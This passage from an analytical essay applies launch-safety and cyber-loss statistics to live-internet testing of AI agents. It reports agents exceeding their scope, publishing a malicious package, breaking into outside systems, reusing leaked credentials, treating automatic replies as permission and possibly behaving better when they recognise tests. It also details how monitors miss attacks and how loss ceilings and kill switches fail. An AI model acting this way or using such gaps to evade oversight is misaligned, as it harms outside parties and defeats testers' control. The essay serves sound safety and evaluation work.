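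The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 could therefore reflect better training, the newer model's better recognition of tests, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. A tester who entered 0.3% into the calculation would be assuming the most favourable explanation. It would be safer to start from the older model's rate and lower it only on evidence from situations the new model doesn't recognise as tests.

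### New rockets and new models

Launch operators face a similar problem with a rocket that has hardly flown. Until it has flown twice, they estimate its chance of failure from the record of similar vehicles, which section 450.131 in the eCFR describes as those "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". A near miss counts as a failure if it could have sent debris outside the normal path, on that mission or a future one. An agent tester who followed this rule would count a malicious proposal as a failure even if the maintainer refused it.

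The FAA's draft guidance *Probability of Failure Analysis*, opened for comment in *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025), tells operators to divide a flight into phases and separates two kinds of failure probability for each phase. The observed probability applies to every flight that starts, while the conditional probability applies only to flights that have completed all the earlier phases. AISI's simulated rates resemble conditional probabilities, so a tester who treats them as observed probabilities will get the wrong estimate for a whole run.

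Deciding which models count as similar is harder. The simulated results suggest that the developer's previous model, the obvious choice, is a poor guide. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, so the predecessor's rate would have been too low an estimate both times. For Mythos 5.1, the predecessor's rate would have been 200 times higher than the measured rate.

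A similar training process might be a better guide. The launch rule likewise lets operators consider how the developer designed and tested its vehicles, and how experienced its team is, when they divide the total probability among failure modes. But an outside tester may know little about how a model was trained, which AISI's researchers list as a limitation of their own work.

Basing the estimate on tests run in similar circumstances looks more promising. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra misbehaved most and added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Since one sentence cut the rate by a factor of more than six, results from tests with different instructions may be a poor guide to the next test. Under an older FAA guide, the estimate should similarly account for changes to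 a vehicle's configuration.

A tester could therefore begin with the record of all recent models in the same set-up and adjust it as the new model's own runs come in. AISI's 10 bad runs in 122 are roughly one in 12. If the tester gives that record the weight of just 12 runs, and the new model then completes 40 clean ones, the estimate becomes

(1 + 0) ÷ (12 + 40) = 1.9%

If the tester gives the old record its full weight, the estimate is 10 ÷ (122 + 40), or 6.2%. The weight depends on how similar the tester thinks the models are. No formula can supply it, but the tester has to write it down, so others can challenge it.

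### When runs are not independent

The confidence intervals and the zero-failure rule assume that runs are independent. AISI's runs were not independent, because those that used the same model shared its weaknesses, a number of runs shared a faulty prompt, and some agents picked up accounts or credentials that other agents had left in public view.

A shared flaw leaves the average unchanged but concentrates the bad runs in fewer campaigns. Suppose one campaign in ten has a flawed prompt, and each run in such a campaign has a 20% chance of going wrong. In the other campaigns, no runs go wrong. The average rate is 2% per run, so a campaign of 100 runs has two bad runs on average. If runs went wrong independently at that rate, 13% of campaigns would have no bad runs. With the shared flaw, 90% have none, and the others have about 20 each.

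A clean campaign is then weak evidence. By the zero-failure rule, 100 clean runs would suggest that fewer than 3% of runs cause harm, but here nine campaigns in ten would be clean however much harm the flawed ones caused. For faults of this kind, the tester has to count campaigns rather than runs, so even 3,000 clean runs, in 30 campaigns of 100, would show only that fewer than about one campaign in ten has a serious flaw.

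The same problem affects the simulated study. If GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs were independent, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.6%. But they were five attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and an agent that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. If the repeats added no information, the study would amount to 100 runs, and the upper limit would be 3%.

Some shared causes affect runs at more than one laboratory. When GPT-6 Astra asked for permission during its simulated runs, the test software automatically replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." In the ten most provocative scenarios, the model asked about a specific action in 82% of runs and took the reply as permission in 44%. The reply is the default in Inspect, a widely used testing tool, so it could be weakening the limits on agents in many test campaigns at once.

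When agents use what others have left behind, the average number of bad runs goes up. If each bad run leads, on average, to half of another, then each run that goes wrong on its own produces a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 bad runs. AISI's 9 in 43 may already include some of this effect, so it could overstate how often Mythos 5 goes wrong on its own and understate what would happen in a much longer campaign.

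Testers can reduce these dependencies more easily than they can model them. They can run a small batch and read the transcripts before starting the rest. They can vary the wording of the prompt so that one bad sentence doesn't affect every run. Between batches, they can search for accounts and messages that agents have left online and remove them.

### Estimating what testing cannot reach

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate the risk of behaviour that is too rare to observe directly. A model doesn't always answer a prompt in the same way, so each prompt has some probability of producing a given bad response. This probability is tiny for most prompts and much larger for a few. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of prompts increases. By fitting that pattern to a small sample,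 they could forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many prompts.

If the pattern held for agents, 3,000 simulated runs could help estimate the risk of harm in 3 million. But the method needs a probability for each starting point, which is much harder to get for a run of several hundred steps than for one answer. It also assumes that future tasks resemble the sample, which would no longer be true with a new model or a faulty prompt.

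Testers can partly avoid the first obstacle by rerunning single decisions. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan to publish a malicious package, the model went ahead about 77% of the time. When Anthropic restarted its internal research model at the point where it had called off its attack, the model backed away in only about 5.5% of attempts, so one lucky stop in a live run can make a model look far safer than it is.

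Experts can estimate quantities for which there is no data, such as the chance that a stolen password leads to an injury. In a good procedure, each expert gives a range before hearing the others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organiser already knows. A tester could ask experts to predict the results of a simulation before seeing them, and weight their other estimates by how accurate those predictions were.

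Events in 2026 are a reason for caution about experts, however. Even experts who agree may all overlook the same risks. AISI did not foresee that agents would approach real people, and Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Ziosi and colleagues say the field has no stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly.

Any of these methods can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility:

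P(harm) = P(harm if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a million per run. The tester thinks there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011

This is 11 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a billion would barely change the total. And 1% looks optimistic for agent tests, because two companies and a contractor ran tests in 2026 with an open connection that the developers believed was closed.

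The objection to this approach is that the two new probabilities are guesses, and a pessimist could use them to block any test. Launch rules offer a partial check. Section 450.101 requires an operator's method to give results that match previous accidents and tests or are more cautious. An agent tester could apply its own method to AISI's test, using only what was known on the morning the test began. A method that put the chance of a bad run at one in 1,000 would have predicted about 0.12 bad runs. There were ten, so the tester should not use that method for the next campaign.

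Passing that check would show that the method can handle the kind of failure that has already happened, but the July test is only one campaign, so passing would not justify a figure of one in a million. For failures nobody has seen yet, the tester is better off limiting the harm a bad run could do than trying to prove that bad runs will almost never happen.

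## When the possible loss has no clear ceiling

A falling rocket's mass, its propellant and the number of people beneath it limit the damage it can do, so an analyst who badly misjudges the chance of failure can still say how bad a failure could be. Malicious code has no such clear limit, because it can copy itself and millions of machines may run the same software. If an agent releases code that spreads, the damage depends mostly on how other people have connected and maintained their computers, which the tester can neither control nor see.

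### The Morris worm and NotPetya

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm, which is a program that spreads on its own, began copying itself across the internet. Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, had written it and released it as an experiment, but he quickly lost control of it. The first reports came in at 9 p.m., and the worm had infected thousands of computers by early morning, according to the US Congress's audit agency (GAO, 1989). It exploited flaws in two common utility programs, guessed passwords, and used a convenience feature that let machines on a local network log in to one another without a password.

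Nobody knows exactly how many computers the worm reached. The usual figure of 6,000, about a tenth of the internet at the time, apparently came from someone extrapolating from the share infected at MIT. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The security expert Clifford Stoll told The Harvard Crimson (1988) that the losses were $2 million. The worm destroyed no files, so the cost was mainly staff time and lost computing time. But experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. The damage stayed small because of what the worm did on each machine, and its author could not limit how many machines it reached.

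NotPetya, released in June 2017 as a weapon rather than an experiment, also spread further than its makers intended. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how Russian military intelligence planted it in accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Microsoft had already published a patch for the main flaw it exploited, but NotPetya could steal passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones.

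The study identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly. They reported about $1.8 billion in total costs, including $670 million at the drug company Merck. Their customers, whose own systems were mostly fine, lost another $7.3 billion because their suppliers had stopped working. These figures leave out Ukraine, where the security firm ESET placed 80% of the damage, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). A tester who counted only losses on infected machines would miss most of the total.

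The usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost is $10 billion, from the White House. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected 93 published estimates for 24 large cyber events, and those for NotPetya ranged from $3 billion to $57 billion. On his list, two email worms from 2003 and 2004, SoBig and MyDoom, cost nearly four times as much as NotPetya, although he warns that many estimates come from popular articles with no stated method. So people who study these events don't agree on which was the largest, let alone on how large the next one could be.

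Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 outside systems, but it could have run on many more, because the number depended on how many people installed it before PyPI removed it.

### What a heavy tail is

Some averages stabilize after relatively few observations. Adding the world's tallest person to a room of 1,000 people barely changes the average height, but adding the richest person may raise the average wealth a thousandfold. Wealth has a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large values make up much of the total.

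The simplest heavy-tailed pattern is the Pareto law, also known as a power law. For losses above some minimum u, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (u ÷ x)^α

The exponent α determines how fast large losses become rare. A loss ten times as large is about 32 times as rare when the exponent is 1.5, but only five times as rare when it is 0.7.

The average loss is finite only if the exponent is above 1. The reason is easiest to see with losses sorted into bands of $10,000 to $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, and so on. Losses in each band are ten times as large as in the one before. With an exponent of 1.5, they are also about 32 times as rare, so each band adds about a third as much to the average as the last, and the total soon levels off. With an exponent of 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the last, so the total grows without limit.

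When losses have an infinite average, each single loss is still finite, but the average of the losses recorded so far tends to keep rising as more come in. This happens because sooner or later one loss is larger than most of the others combined.

### What studies of cyber losses have found

Most attempts to fit real cyber losses have put the exponent below 1. In the earliest, *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), Maillart and Sornette used 956 thefts and leaks of personal records. A Pareto law fitted well above about 70,000 records per breach, and the exponent was much the same for businesses, universities, governments and hospitals. They also inferred that once someone has broken into an organisation, taking a great many records is hardly more difficult than taking a few.

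In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) studied a larger dataset of 619 breaches, each of more than 50,000 records. They found that the tail of the distribution of breach sizes was becoming heavier.

Financial losses need not follow the same pattern as numbers of records. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) therefore took actual costs from a database of companies' operational losses and modelled the extreme ones separately from the "cyber risks of daily life". The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the exponents from this line of work. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reached a similar result for financial losses in a range of business sectors, as did *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) using three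 separate databases.

The newest study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to test whether "kittens", events that cost less than $1 billion, follow the same law as the catastrophes above that threshold. The researchers found this plausible.

| Study | What it measured | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Records per breach, 2000 to 2008 | 0.7, give or take 0.1 |
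| Wheatley and colleagues | Records per breach, 2007 to 2015 | Falling from 0.57 to 0.37 |
| Eling and Wirfs | Costs in money | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* | Costs in money, 2008 to 2020 | Mostly below 1 |
| Eling and colleagues | Records and costs, from 2001 | Below 1 in most cases |
| Henderson and colleagues | Victims per event, converted to money | About 0.70 to 0.85 |

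With any of these exponents, the average loss is infinite unless something limits the size of the loss. For comparison, the same review reports exponents of about 0.9 for one insurer's marine losses and between 0.7 and 1.2 for banks' operational losses, so cyber losses are at the heavy-tailed end of a range insurers already know.

The studies draw on similar sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses* argues that much of this research, including that of Eling and Wirfs, relies on public databases that nobody can show to be complete or representative. In the largest database that Eling and colleagues used, only 5,789 of about 111,000 incidents had a known financial loss. If small losses go unreported more often than large ones, the data will make losses look worse overall than they are, although studies that look only at large events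 partly avoid this problem.

These losses are also an imperfect guide to agent tests, because many were caused by criminals and governments who wanted to steal or destroy something, while an agent trying to finish an exercise might stop once it had what it needed. Eling and colleagues found that the tail for malicious incidents was getting heavier, while the tail for accidents was stable or getting lighter. A break-in by a test agent resembles both kinds of incident, and nobody has enough examples to fit a curve. An exponent of 0.7 is a reasonable assumption for planning, but no one has measured it for agents.

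### How the average depends on the cap

Suppose an incident costs at least $10,000, losses follow a Pareto law, and nothing can cost more than a cap, H. Any loss that would have been larger counts as H. For any exponent other than 1, the average loss is

E = u + u ÷ (1 − α) × [(H ÷ u)^(1 − α) − 1]

The formula starts with u because every loss is at least that large. The rest adds up the chances that the loss exceeds each higher amount, up to H. With an exponent of 0.7, a u of $10,000 and a cap H of $10 billion, H ÷ u is a million, and a million to the power 0.3 is 63.1. The average loss is then $10,000 + $10,000 ÷ 0.3 × 62.1, or about $2.1 million.

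| Exponent | Average with a $10 billion cap | With a $100 billion cap | With a $3.5 trillion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.85 | $470,000 | $690,000 | $1.2 million |
| 0.7 | $2.1 million | $4.2 million | $12 million |
| 0.6 | $6.3 million | $16 million | $65 million |

The first cap is roughly the cost of NotPetya. The last cap comes from a scenario that the insurance market Lloyd's of London published in 2023, in which an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years.

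With an exponent of 1.5, the cap makes no practical difference. With 0.7, the average loss doubles when the cap rises tenfold. About two-thirds of the $2.1 million average comes from losses above $1 billion, which occur in about one incident in 3,200. The tester would get little warning of this from ordinary incidents, because a few dozen typical cases could look much the same under either exponent. Half of all losses are below about $27,000 with 0.7 and below about $16,000 with 1.5.

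### Whether expected harm can still decide

An infinite average loss is a reason not to use expected harm, because every campaign with any chance of causing such a loss would have infinite expected harm. Cutting that chance from one in ten to one in a million would not lower the figure, and no such campaign could meet the limit. If the tester makes the average finite by capping the loss, the choice of cap may decide whether the campaign passes.

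One objection is that an infinite average is a feature of the model. Real losses are finite, because the world has only so much money and so many computers. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean law, and notes that analysts often cut off the tail or make it thinner beyond a certain point. The objection also has some force in practice, because the average grows much more slowly than the cap. At an exponent of 0.7, raising the cap from $10 billion to $3.5 trillion, a factor of 350, raises the average by a factor of six. Other inputs, such as the chance that an agent goes out of scope, may be just as uncertain.

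But past data are a poor source for the cap. Wheatley and colleagues found strong statistical evidence for a maximum breach size, which they put at about 200 million records and expected to grow by half over five years. Hackers had already broken into Yahoo in 2013, before that analysis, but it became public only in 2017 that the breach involved nearly 3 billion accounts. With the exponent Wheatley and colleagues estimated for 2015, raising the maximum to 3 billion increases the average large breach from about 6 million records to about 32 million.

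NotPetya's $10 billion is the largest loss so far from one supply-chain compromise, but a future loss could be larger. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) treats it as the "empirical upper bound". Under a Pareto law with an exponent of 0.7, an event that passes $10 billion has a 20% chance of passing $100 billion.

Two sources are more reassuring about the largest losses. Henderson and colleagues expect an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion about once every 206 years, which they regard as catastrophic but not extraordinary compared with other kinds of insurance. Johansmeyer points out that 16 of his 24 events happened between 1998 and 2007, and argues that a far larger one is much less likely than people fear. He may be right, but under 30 years of history is weak evidence about an event that comes once in two centuries, and that history includes no agents like those that testers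 now connect to the internet.

### Limiting the probability of a large loss

A tester can avoid using the average loss by setting an *exceedance* limit, which restricts the probability that losses exceed a stated amount. For example, the limit might allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of losses above $10 million. This probability is defined even if no average exists, and it doesn't depend on the cap as long as the cap is higher than the stated amount.

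The chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion still depends on the exponent. It is 1 in 1,000 with an exponent of 0.6 and about 1 in 18,000 with 0.85. An exceedance limit also doesn't distinguish between losses above its threshold. Two campaigns could each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more than $10 million in losses, even if one never causes more than $11 million and the other occasionally causes $10 billion.

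When a possible loss has no clear ceiling, regulators limit the probability of exceeding each size of loss. They plot these probabilities as a curve, as in the risk profiles the FAA accepts for launches, and require the whole curve to stay below a line. They set the slope of the line according to how much worse they consider one large accident than many small ones. A loss ten times as large must be ten times as rare if the line is neutral, but might have to be 100 times as rare if the line builds in an aversion to catastrophe.

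Suppose a campaign has a 1 in 5 chance of an incident costing more than $10,000, and the exponent is 0.7. Both invented limits below start from a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding $1 million.

| Loss exceeds | This campaign | Neutral limit | Catastrophe-averse limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 126 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| $10 million | 1 in 630 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
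| $1 billion | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The campaign passes at $1 million and fails at all the other loss sizes, by a margin that grows with the loss. Halving the chance of an incident would lower the whole curve, but the curve would still be flatter than the limit and would cross it at a larger loss. With any exponent below 1, a campaign can stay under even the neutral line at every size only if something caps the losses.

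Maillart and Sornette calculate that, with an exponent of 0.7, total losses grow as the number of events to the power 1.4. Ten times as many events would therefore typically produce about 25 times the total loss, so a yearly limit on total losses cannot simply be divided into equal limits for each campaign, as a limit on expected injuries can.

### The collider dispute

An exceedance limit requires someone to decide how improbable an enormous loss has to be. Physicists faced this question in 1999, when the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was about to start a new particle collider. Some people worried that it might produce "killer strangelets", a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence that depended less on theory, and found it in the survival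 of the Moon and stars through billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

One group concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this bound by the world's population of 6 billion to get up to 120 expected deaths. Under the other group's most cautious assumptions, the figure was 60,000. Kent asks whether anyone would approve the experiment if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. If they wouldn't, the bound is not reassuring enough on its own, because most people consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths.

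Kent then looked for a stricter standard in existing policy. British radiation guidelines capped the risk of an event that might kill about five people at one in a million a year. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger than five, so a consistent limit for a global catastrophe would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If future generations count too, he suggests 10⁻²² a year.

The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population. His objection has some merit, because the bound is the highest risk the evidence doesn't rule out, so 120 is not a forecast. Kent himself stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But the physicists had offered the bound as sufficient reassurance, so it is fair to ask what would follow if the risk were that high.

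Other objections are harder to answer. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ might stop many useful activities, because hardly anyone could show that they met it. Kent thinks this worry is premature until someone gives specific examples. Scientific work also has a small chance of enormous benefits, such as a discovery that saves millions of lives, and a calculation that includes tiny chances of disaster should include those too. Kent concedes this but replies that the physicists had claimed the risk was negligible, not that the benefits justified it. More generally, if a large enough possible loss can outweigh any low probability, whoever imagines the worst disaster can control the decision, however weak the case for that disaster is.

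Some of those involved proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent rejects the test, arguing that an unavoidable risk doesn't justify imposing an avoidable one on other people.

The objection that disaster scenarios are flimsy stories is weaker for agent tests than for colliders. Nobody has seen a killer strangelet, whereas self-spreading code has caused billions of dollars of damage, and agents under test have already published malicious software. A tester can reasonably ignore disasters for which no one can describe a mechanism, much as launch operators consider only failures that a methodical assessment would identify, but that rule would not exclude a worm.

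Under Kent's test, if a tester would refuse to run a campaign certain to cost outsiders $1,000, a $10 billion loss, the scale of NotPetya, would need a probability below 1 in 10 million per campaign. Any aversion to catastrophe would lower that limit further. Confirming such a low probability from experience would take about 30 million campaigns without such a loss, and a calculated figure that small would mean little once the tester allowed for errors in the model. Kent also recommends agreeing on acceptable limits before a particular experiment comes up, and involving experts with no stake in it. Testers could do both now, but neither would make such a small probability easier to establish.

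### Building a ceiling into the test

The remaining option is to make the large loss impossible, or as unlikely as the tester can make it. A *loss ceiling* is an upper limit on the damage one run can do. The tester builds it into the test, so it should hold however badly the agent behaves. The Pareto calculation shows how much a ceiling helps.

| Exponent | Average loss with a $100 billion cap | Average loss with a $1 million ceiling |
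|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | $690,000 | $76,000 |
| 0.7 | $4.2 million | $109,000 |
| 0.6 | $16 million | $143,000 |

The ceiling lowers the average loss and makes the exponent matter much less. Depending on which study was right, the tester's answer could be wrong by a factor of more than 20 without the ceiling, but less than two with it. A tester who distrusts all the studies can ignore them, because the average loss from an incident can never exceed the ceiling. If the chance of an incident is at most 1 in 5 and the ceiling is $1 million, the expected loss is at most $200,000 whatever the distribution.

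A tester sets a ceiling on the possible loss mostly by restricting what the agent can do. If the agent needs software, it can download a copy stored locally. If it needs an account or money, the tester can supply an account that gives access to nothing valuable or a prepaid card with $50 on it. A filter between the agent and the internet can allow a few named sites and block uploads, messages and new registrations. The tester then finds the ceiling by estimating the harm from the worst possible use of every remaining permission, including harm to people affected indirectly.

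That last step rules out an agent that may publish code for others to run, even if it can reach only one website and has no money. The possible loss has no useful ceiling because it depends on who installs the code and what they connect it to. The same applies to an agent that may propose changes to a popular open-source project. Read-only access is safer but not harmless, since a request for a web page can exploit a flaw in the server that receives it. Anthropic found that Claude had used a basic flaw to run commands on a real server.

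The tester also has to add up the ceilings across runs. A hundred runs with a ceiling of $1 million each could cost $100 million if they shared a fault, and AISI's agents shared accounts. Ceilings on non-financial harms need other units, such as the number of people the agent can contact or records it can read.

These points suggest that where a loss could spread, the tester should not rely on expected harm until there is a ceiling low enough that the tester could put right the worst case, leaving insurance aside. Below the ceiling, average harm can be estimated reliably and the ordinary limits apply. Above it, the tester limits the probability that the ceiling fails and treats any failure as a potential catastrophe, whatever the actual loss. If the tester can't build a ceiling or show that it would hold, the test stays offline.

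Under this rule, the difficulty lies in the chance that the ceiling fails. With the $1 million ceiling and an exponent of 0.7, the average loss is $109,000. If the agent gets past the ceiling in 1% of incidents, and losses can then reach $100 billion, the average rises to about $150,000. At 10% of incidents, it is about $516,000. Both of these higher averages are probably too low, because an agent capable of breaking through the ceiling is likely to do more damage than most. If nothing caps the losses outside, any chance of a breach makes the average infinite again.

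Testers can study a ceiling without endangering anyone by putting a simulated internet behind the filter, telling the agent to get through, and repeating the attempt thousands of times. But the result applies only to the agents they tried, and the next model may find a route that the last one missed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face started in an environment that was supposed to be offline, so a tester setting a ceiling on losses to outsiders before that evaluation would have set it at zero.

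## Stopping a run before it does damage

A loss ceiling can fail, and an agent that stays below one can still hurt somebody. The tester therefore also needs a *termination system*, the equipment, software, people and rules used to detect that a run is becoming dangerous and end it. Rocket operators have used such systems for decades, and American launch rules set a minimum reliability for the best of them.

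### How a launch termination system works

Radar, satellite navigation or onboard sensors measure a rocket's position and velocity many times a second. A computer uses these measurements to calculate the predicted impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. The operator watches this point because it can reach a town while the rocket is still over the sea.

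The calculation is simple if the analyst ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. A rocket at height h, rising at speed v, would reach the ground after

t = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At a height of 50 kilometres, rising at 1,000 metres per second, the rocket would take 246 seconds to come down. If it is also travelling east at 1,000 metres per second, it would land about 246 kilometres to the east. Now suppose the engines add 20 metres per second to the eastward speed every second, while the rate of climb stays the same. The predicted impact point moves almost 7 kilometres in the next second.

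Before the flight, the operator draws limits on the map that the impact point must not cross. Section 450.108 in the eCFR requires these limits to allow for the delay between a violation and the system's response. In the example, the impact point would travel about 20 kilometres in three seconds, so a system with a three-second delay needs a limit at least that far short of the town.

When a rocket violates a limit, an officer on the ground sends a radio command or an onboard computer acts automatically. The flight termination system then shuts down the engines or breaks up the vehicle so that the debris falls short of the protected area. This system usually has its own power supply and works separately from the steering computer, since a steering fault may be the reason for ending the flight.

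The operator must also decide in advance what to do if the tracking data become unreliable. The system must end the flight if the rocket could still violate a limit and either the data are invalid or the rocket is approaching a condition likely to disable the termination system. In either case the rocket may still be on course, but an operator who waited for proof that it was off course might no longer be able to stop it.

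### What a reliability of 0.999 requires

When a foreseeable failure would do enough damage to require the stricter kind of system, section 450.145 requires the equipment on board to have a "design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence". Any equipment on the ground must separately meet the same standard. If stopping the rocket depends on both, their combined reliability is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, which means about one failure in 500 attempts.

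Under the zero-failure rule, an operator would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row to show this reliability by testing alone, which is not feasible because it would mean destroying that many rockets. The operator instead calculates the reliability from the design and supports the calculation with tests of the parts. It gives the FAA its reliability analyses for all the subsystems, its procedures for checking the tracking data, and its plans for testing components before acceptance and again before flight. It must also measure conditions during flights to check that they are no harsher than the equipment's designers assumed.

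Duplicate equipment can make the target easier to reach. If two receivers each work 97% of the time and fail independently, both fail in only 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009, of cases, which gives a reliability of 0.9991. But if one in ten of each receiver's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a manufacturing fault, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.0037, and the pair no longer meets the target.

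For less severe dangers, section 450.143 sets no reliability figure. The operator has to design the system so that no credible fault in it increases the risk to the public, and show that the system works in conditions harsher than expected.

The launch operator's diagram of the stricter system must include the subsystems used to decide on an abort as well as those that carry it out. An agent tester who quoted 0.999 for an off switch alone would describe only part of what a launch operator has to analyse.

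### The counterparts in an agent test

Each part of the launch system has a rough equivalent for agents.

| In a launch | In an agent test |
|---|---|
| Tracking of position and velocity | A monitor that follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic |
| Limits drawn before the flight | A written scope listing permitted targets, actions and websites |
| Separation from the steering computer | A network gate and access keys outside the agent's reach |
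| A radio command or automatic trigger | Software that blocks an action and alerts a person |
| Engine shutdown or destruction | Closing the gate, stopping the model and revoking credentials |
| An abort rule for lost tracking data | A gate that closes when the monitor falls silent |

AISI had no purpose-built monitor in July, and its general security software issued an alert only when it detected traffic going through Tor. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute introduced real-time monitoring before resuming its highest-risk tests.

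Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the software around the model carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. This is possible because an agent acts in separate steps, so a tester can hold each one until the classifier has checked it. Launch operators can't pause a rocket this way, because it keeps moving while they decide.

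The monitor needs a scope to check against. Anthropic asks outside testers to give their monitors the limits of the exercise and to have them end any run that violates those limits. Testers could check the limits beforehand by borrowing from rocket launch rules, which require any path a rocket may follow without an abort to meet the collective risk limit as if it were the planned route. They would ask whether the campaign would still be acceptable if the agent did everything the scope allows in every run, which would rule out a scope that lets the agent "use the internet as needed."

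The same filter can control network access and enforce a loss ceiling, provided it runs on a separate machine. It does not need to judge the agent's intent. Anthropic now wants the test environment's only outside connection, by default, to be the one to the model, with the keys for that connection stored outside the environment.

Stopping the model may not stop the programs it has started, because the model often runs on the developer's servers while its programs run on the tester's machines. If the tester cuts off only the model, an upload or a network scan may continue. It is safer to close the network gate first and then stop the model.

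Revoking credentials takes away the accounts and passwords an agent uses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that can halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and then block the credentials involved. A tester can do much the same with accounts it supplied, but it needs help from others to cancel a stolen password or close an account the agent opened on a public platform.

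Anthropic's August rules call for continuous monitoring but do not specify what should happen if the monitor stops working. The monitor could send the gate a signal every five seconds, and the gate could close if it receives nothing for ten seconds. An agent that acts every ten seconds could then take about one action unobserved. This is stricter than the launch rule, which allows a rocket to continue without valid data if it can no longer violate a limit. Testers can be stricter because they can usually restart a run, while an operator who destroys a rocket loses it.

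They can also test the switch directly. If each trial takes a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours and endanger nobody. The trials should include an overloaded network, a crashed monitor and many simultaneous runs, since repeating one easy case 3,000 times would show little about the difficult ones. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model try to escape before the live test, while it has no internet access and is closely supervised. This resembles the launch requirement to test equipment beyond its expected conditions.

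### How often monitors notice

A reliable switch is useful only if something triggers it in time:

P(stopped) = d × r

The system stops a dangerous run with probability d × r, where d is the probability that the monitor detects the danger early enough and r is the probability that the switch then works. If the monitor detects half of dangerous runs in time and the switch works 99.9% of the time, the system stops 0.5 × 0.999, or 49.95%, of dangerous runs.

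| Dangerous runs detected in time | Unstopped per 1,000 with a 0.9 switch | Unstopped per 1,000 with a 0.999 switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | About 500 |
| 93% | 163 | 71 |
| 99.9% | 101 | 2 |

With the weakest monitor, replacing the 0.999 switch with a perfect one would stop only one more dangerous run in 2,000. Raising detection from 50% to 60% would stop about 200 more in 2,000. The earlier example assumed a 10% chance that nothing stops an out-of-scope action in time. If a poor monitor raises that chance to 50%, the estimate of harm rises from one harmful run in 500 to one in 100.

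The 50% is close to a real result. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its sabotage monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each through the monitor ten times. The monitor caught eight of them every time and 20 never. The company reported a rate of 50%, which is the share of attacks caught at least once. The other 12 attacks must have been caught between one and nine times each, so the average detection rate for a single check was between 23% and 47%.

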